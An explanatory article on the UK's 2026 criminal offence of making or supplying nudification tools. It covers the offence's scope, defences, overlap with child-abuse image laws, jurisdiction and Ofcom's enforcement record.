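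When the Bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, one peer called the ban on making and supplying the tools "proportionate and necessary", according to Parallel Parliament. The peer also warned that search engines and platforms must not direct people to nudification software or profit from it, citing a Bloomberg report published that day on the money Apple and Google had made from such apps. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply nudification tools as crimes, but not possessing them.

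### Who deserves the credit

In the headline of its response to the December pledge, the IWF described the ban as "following IWF campaign". But two months later, Hanson and Levitt attributed the new clause to the VAWG strategy and to Bertin's amendment in committee, and did not mention the IWF.

The ministers' letter is only weak evidence against the IWF. The ministers were writing to a fellow peer about amendments, so they would naturally thank the parliamentarians who had proposed them. They were also explaining a clause, while the IWF was commenting on the earlier promise. Bertin's amendment probably did not produce that promise alone, because a government is unlikely to add a new criminal offence to a cross-government strategy in nine days. Levitt had told peers on 9 December that ministers were already considering what to do. Bertin's review, which recommended a ban ten months before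 the pledge, is more likely to have influenced them.

The IWF had influence of its own. It has provided the secretariat for a cross-party group of MPs and peers on children's online safety since 2020, and the then Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, visited it in March 2025. Ministers used its Report Remove figures to justify the ban and quoted its chief executive in the announcement. This suggests that the IWF helped make the case for the ban, but it doesn't show that ministers would have refused without it. By the end of April 2025, Internet Matters, Bertin and de Souza had all publicly asked for a ban, and de Souza welcomed the pledge as something she had "pushed for".

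The government itself chose to punish people who supply nudification apps but not people who possess them. Bertin had fought for a possession offence until the Bill's final weeks, and the IWF had joined an international call for one in February.

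## What the offence covers and how it has been enforced since June 2026

Section 66I applies to people who provide nudification tools. Their customers fall under the separate offences of creating or requesting a fake nude of an adult without consent (sections 66E and 66F) and making an indecent image of a child.

### Four acts and one test

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make a generator of purported intimate images, adapt something into one, supply one or offer to supply one. A programmer who finishes a nudification tool but never releases it has still made one, and a seller who advertises one has offered to supply it even if nobody buys it.

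The Act calls the tool a "thing", which includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Including services matters because customers of a website or bot receive only the finished picture, not the software. Ministers also made explicit that services are covered by the CSA image-generator offence. In Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones welcomes that change because modern AI is often a cloud service rather than a program on a hard drive. "Information in electronic form" should cover the file that contains a trained AI model. Since the thing need only "facilitate" the creation of images, a small add-on file that makes a general model better at nudification should count too.

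A skilled user can make a fake nude with many ordinary programs, so the offence depends on the program's purpose. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied it for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A court could presumably look at the tool's name, its advertisements and sample pictures, and what most customers do with it. Because the supplier's private intentions don't settle the matter, the test removes the main difficulty with the older offence of assisting someone else's crime, where a supplier could deny having expected customers to do anything illegal.

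The maximum sentence is three years in prison, a fine or both. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months goes on the sex offenders register.

### Defences, and the objection that the ban is too broad

The definition of the offence does not mention consent. Hanson and Levitt told the opposition that it would capture all intimate image generators, whether or not people used them consensually. Consent is relevant only to a defence, which requires the supplier to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without the consent of the person shown.

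One objection to this is that the ban catches harmless businesses. A couple who make fake nudes of themselves commit no image offence, but whoever supplied the software may have to prove a defence in court. Section 66I also has no exemption for the medical tools that Levitt had wanted to protect. A company whose software previews the results of breast surgery from a clothed photo would have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence, or argue that no reasonable person would regard its product as a generator of intimate images.

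The clinic's supplier could probably manage this, since it sells to professionals who record their patients' consent. A hobbyist who releases an erotic image tool for consenting adults would find it much harder, because they cannot check whose photo somebody uploads. But if prosecutors had to show that a tool was meant for non-consensual use, suppliers could easily evade the ban with a line in their terms of service. Putting the burden on the supplier seems reasonable, because the supplier decides what checks to build in. Some lawful uses may disappear, though, because nobody wants to risk supplying the tool.

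Some campaigners thought the government was being too lenient. End Violence Against Women's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* called for a "real ban" without loopholes, based on regulation as well as criminal law.

The Act contains separate defences for people who make or supply a tool to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom and those assisting its online safety work. The crime-prevention defence is not limited to police officers, so a charity or researcher could use it. Section 66I does not criminalise merely possessing a nudification tool, though making test images with it could still break the laws on images.

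Internet companies have their own protection. A provider does not commit the offence by carrying data across a network, or by storing a tool that a user uploaded, if it did not know what the tool was and promptly removes it or disables access once it finds out. The police and the IWF can therefore put pressure on hosting companies easily, because a host that ignores a clear warning loses the protection, although prosecutors would still have to prove the offence itself. It is less certain how the protection applies to an app store that reviews an app, recommends it and takes a share of the income, since this goes well beyond storing a user's file.

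If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is also guilty. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), another part of the Act makes a company criminally liable when a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

The section sets no minimum age of its own, whereas Bertin's possession offence would have applied only to adults. A pupil who passes a copy of a nudification app to a classmate could therefore count as a supplier, at least on its wording.

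### Tools that people use on children

The CSA image-generator offence covers some of the same ground, but it is stricter and has a different target.

| | Section 66I offence | CSA image-generator offence |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Fake intimate images that appear to show an adult | Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children; outside Scotland, most prohibited images too |
| Acts | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | The same four, plus possessing |
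| Purpose of the tool | Judged by what a reasonable person would consider | "Made or adapted for use" to create the images, with no reasonable-person test |
| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Where it applies | England and Wales | The whole UK |
| Start date | 29 June 2026 | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |

Possession matters more here because offenders collect and trade models trained on particular children. The government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 describes a webpage the IWF found that linked to models with the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. A person has a defence if they received such a model unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was.

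Neither offence deals directly with the case that worried the Children's Commissioner, in which a supplier markets a tool for pictures of adults and a customer uses it on a child. Section 66I uses the definition of a purported intimate image in section 66E, and Helen Holder, a solicitor at the law firm Kangs, notes that such an image must appear to be of an adult. A fake nude that clearly appears to show a 12-year-old therefore falls outside that definition.

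The supplier is still guilty under section 66I, because the tool also makes images of adults. The offence is complete when the supplier offers the tool, whoever appears in the photos that customers later upload. The customer is guilty of making an indecent image of a child. The CSA image-generator offence probably does not apply to the supplier unless there is evidence that they made or adapted the tool for images of children, for example by training it on such images. The factsheet says this offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and "will not criminalise AI developers".

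The borrowed definition also limits the reasonable-steps defence to images that appear to show adults. In theory, a supplier could therefore have excellent checks on adult consent, do nothing about photos of children and still have a defence. But reliable checks that the person pictured is a consenting adult would keep out most photos of children too.

A tool that could make images only of children would fall outside section 66I. While the CSA image-generator offence was not in force, someone selling such a tool was in a better position under the new law than someone selling one that made images of adults. The government's online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked that offence as "prospective" in late August, two months after the nudification ban began. Prosecutors could still use the older offence of assisting a crime, which fits better here because every use of such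 a tool is illegal.

### A website, a chatbot and an open model

Before the government published its clause, the Revenge Porn Helpline feared that the ban would cover only tools "designed exclusively" for nudification. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Warns About the Continued Threat of Nudification Apps* predicted that providers would avoid the ban by claiming that nudification was not a primary feature. Section 66I uses neither "exclusively" nor "primary", which removes much of this concern.

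A dedicated nudification website is the simplest case. If it shows before-and-after pictures of undressed women and sells credits for making more, a reasonable person would have little doubt about what it is for. Adding a tool that changes the background of holiday photos would not help the operator. Nor would asking users to tick a box confirming that they have consent, since this prevents almost nothing and could hardly amount to taking all reasonable steps.

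A general image generator with weak safeguards is much harder to classify. Its developer can say that people use it mainly for illustrations and advertisements, and a tool that can produce a fake nude is not necessarily supplied for that use. But the court must consider all the circumstances. If the developer learns that thousands of users are making fake nudes of strangers, keeps the function available and promotes it to paying customers, a jury might well decide that the company is now supplying a nudification tool, whatever it originally built. Until a court rules on such a case, the Helpline's fear remains justified for general-purpose tools, which have caused some of the worst harm. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, citing the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, told the Lords that people had used Grok to make at least 23,000 images featuring children (Parallel Parliament).

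Regulation does not yet fully fill the gap. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that an AI chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if users can interact only with the chatbot and it neither searches multiple websites or databases nor generates pornographic content. According to Kidron, Ofcom said it could not enforce the Act against Grok itself and would instead pursue X for distributing the images. Peers voted for new offences of creating or providing a chatbot that can make illegal content (House of Commons Library, 2026), but the government's summary of the finished *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists only the power to regulate chatbots later.

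How the offence applies to an openly downloadable model depends on what each person does with it. The original developer probably commits no offence by releasing a general model. Someone who then trains it to undress people has adapted it, and is guilty even if they keep the result on their own computer. Someone who uploads the adapted version for others is supplying it. The operator of the site hosting the file is protected until they know what the file is. A person who downloads the adapted model and only keeps it commits no offence under section 66I, because Parliament dropped the possession offence.

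### Suppliers outside England and Wales

Ministers said the nudification ban would apply only in England and Wales, and the offence refers to acts "done in England and Wales". The official text labels section 99 of the Act, which created the offence, "U.K.", probably because the section also amends the UK-wide rules on registering sex offenders.

The Act contains versions of the CSA image-generator offence for Scotland and Northern Ireland, but no equivalent of section 66I for either. Criminal law is largely devolved, so their own legislatures would normally decide whether to ban tools for making fake nudes of adults. Once the CSA image-generator offence is in force, Scottish and Northern Irish police will be able to use it against tools built to generate CSA images, but the Act gives them no new offence for ordinary nudification sites.

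Section 66I covers acts abroad by British nationals and by companies or associations formed under the law of any part of the UK, so a British developer can't avoid it by moving to Spain. It doesn't cover what a foreign developer does in Spain. Prosecutors might argue that a foreign developer who sells to a customer in Leeds is supplying the tool in England, but they would still have to identify the seller and bring them to court.

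Ofcom can act against some foreign operators without arresting anyone. In November 2025, it fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for failing to keep children away from pornographic content and £5,000 for not answering information requests, as BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported. The fines did not cover supplying the tool, since that was still lawful before the ban. The operator had already made the site unavailable to British users, which Ofcom took into account when setting the larger fine.

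Fines are often hard to collect. Oliver Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, gave the figures in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and the £135,000 they paid was less than 2% of the total. Most of the sites Ofcom had pursued were small and based overseas, and some were deliberately structured to avoid enforcement. Fines should be easier to collect from larger companies with assets in Britain.

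Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it in the UK, but only while the site is still breaking its duties. It cannot seek such an order against a site that blocks British users but ignores its fine, even though the site could reopen to them at any time. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek orders against sites that could easily return, or solely because of an unpaid fine. He also wanted clearer rules allowing one order to cover copies of the same site at new addresses. He warned that even with these changes, going through the courts would not be particularly fast. Baroness Owen had made the same complaint in March, telling peers that blocking orders were too slow to comfort a victim whose image was still online (Parallel Parliament).

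For nudification sites, these changes may matter more than longer prison sentences, which mean little to an operator who never visits Britain.

### The first five months

There were no known arrests, charges or prosecutions under section 66I by early December 2026. This does not prove that the offence has failed, because police do not announce every investigation and five months is a short time to build a case against a technology company, particularly if the evidence is abroad.

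The police did not get national guidance on the offence until 15 October, more than three months after it took effect. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is ten pages of non-statutory guidance for chief officers, including those of the transport, defence and nuclear police. It covers the offence, its defences, the protection for internet providers and the liability of company officers.

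Enforcement against suppliers may run into the problems police have had investigating people who use such tools. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), an article by an outside contributor, describes cases involving Grok that stalled because police could not identify suspects, get information from X or pursue people overseas. Suppliers may sometimes be easier to trace because they have to advertise and collect money, but an operator with a company registered in a secretive jurisdiction raises the same problems. When the creation offence came into force, the domestic abuse charity Refuge called conviction rates for intimate image abuse "woefully low" and asked for compulsory training for police and prosecutors.

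Ofcom's most recent action has focused on the images more than the tools. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their platforms. Levitt had told peers in March that Ofcom was planning to require hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. This can stop a known fake nude from spreading between sites, but it can't recognise a newly made one.

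No nudification service is known to have closed or blocked British users because of the ban, and nobody seems to have published a count of the tools available in Britain before and after it. Someone could easily get a rough answer by repeating the earlier search-engine audit from a British internet connection.

The Revenge Porn Helpline proposed measuring success by the speed and number of fake image removals, and by the number of investigations and prosecutions of perpetrators and of the platforms that let them create the images. These figures would show whether the authorities were enforcing the law, but not necessarily whether fewer people were making fake nudes, since prosecutions can rise along with the crime.

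### What the IWF wants next

The IWF now wants technology companies to test AI models and make them safe before releasing them. In March, a month before the Act became law, the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) called on the government to make this compulsory. In a Savanta poll of 2,204 UK adults published alongside the request, 82% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems were safe by design, and 78% agreed that companies should have to test products for AI-related harms before release. Support might have been lower if the questions had mentioned costs or delays.

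The IWF repeated the demand on 10 August, six weeks after the ban began. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, told the new government that ministers must step in if companies would not make their products safe. The NSPCC also called for action to hold AI companies accountable.

The Act lets ministers authorise organisations to test whether models can produce child abuse images, without breaking the law. Kidron objected that this was "permission, not obligation". Her amendment would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess the risk that people could use their services to make such images. A provider that found a risk would have had to report it within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it within 14 days, with penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. She said the government had called the burden "unmanageable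 and unnecessary" at an earlier stage. The government's objection has some force, since the wording covered almost any online service, however unlikely it was to produce an image of anyone. A duty limited to companies that release image generators would be much easier to manage.

Compulsory testing would be most useful for general-purpose generators, where section 66I is least certain, because it would not require proof of what a tool was for. It would help less with open models, which other people can alter after release, unless the tests also measured how easily someone could remove the safeguards.
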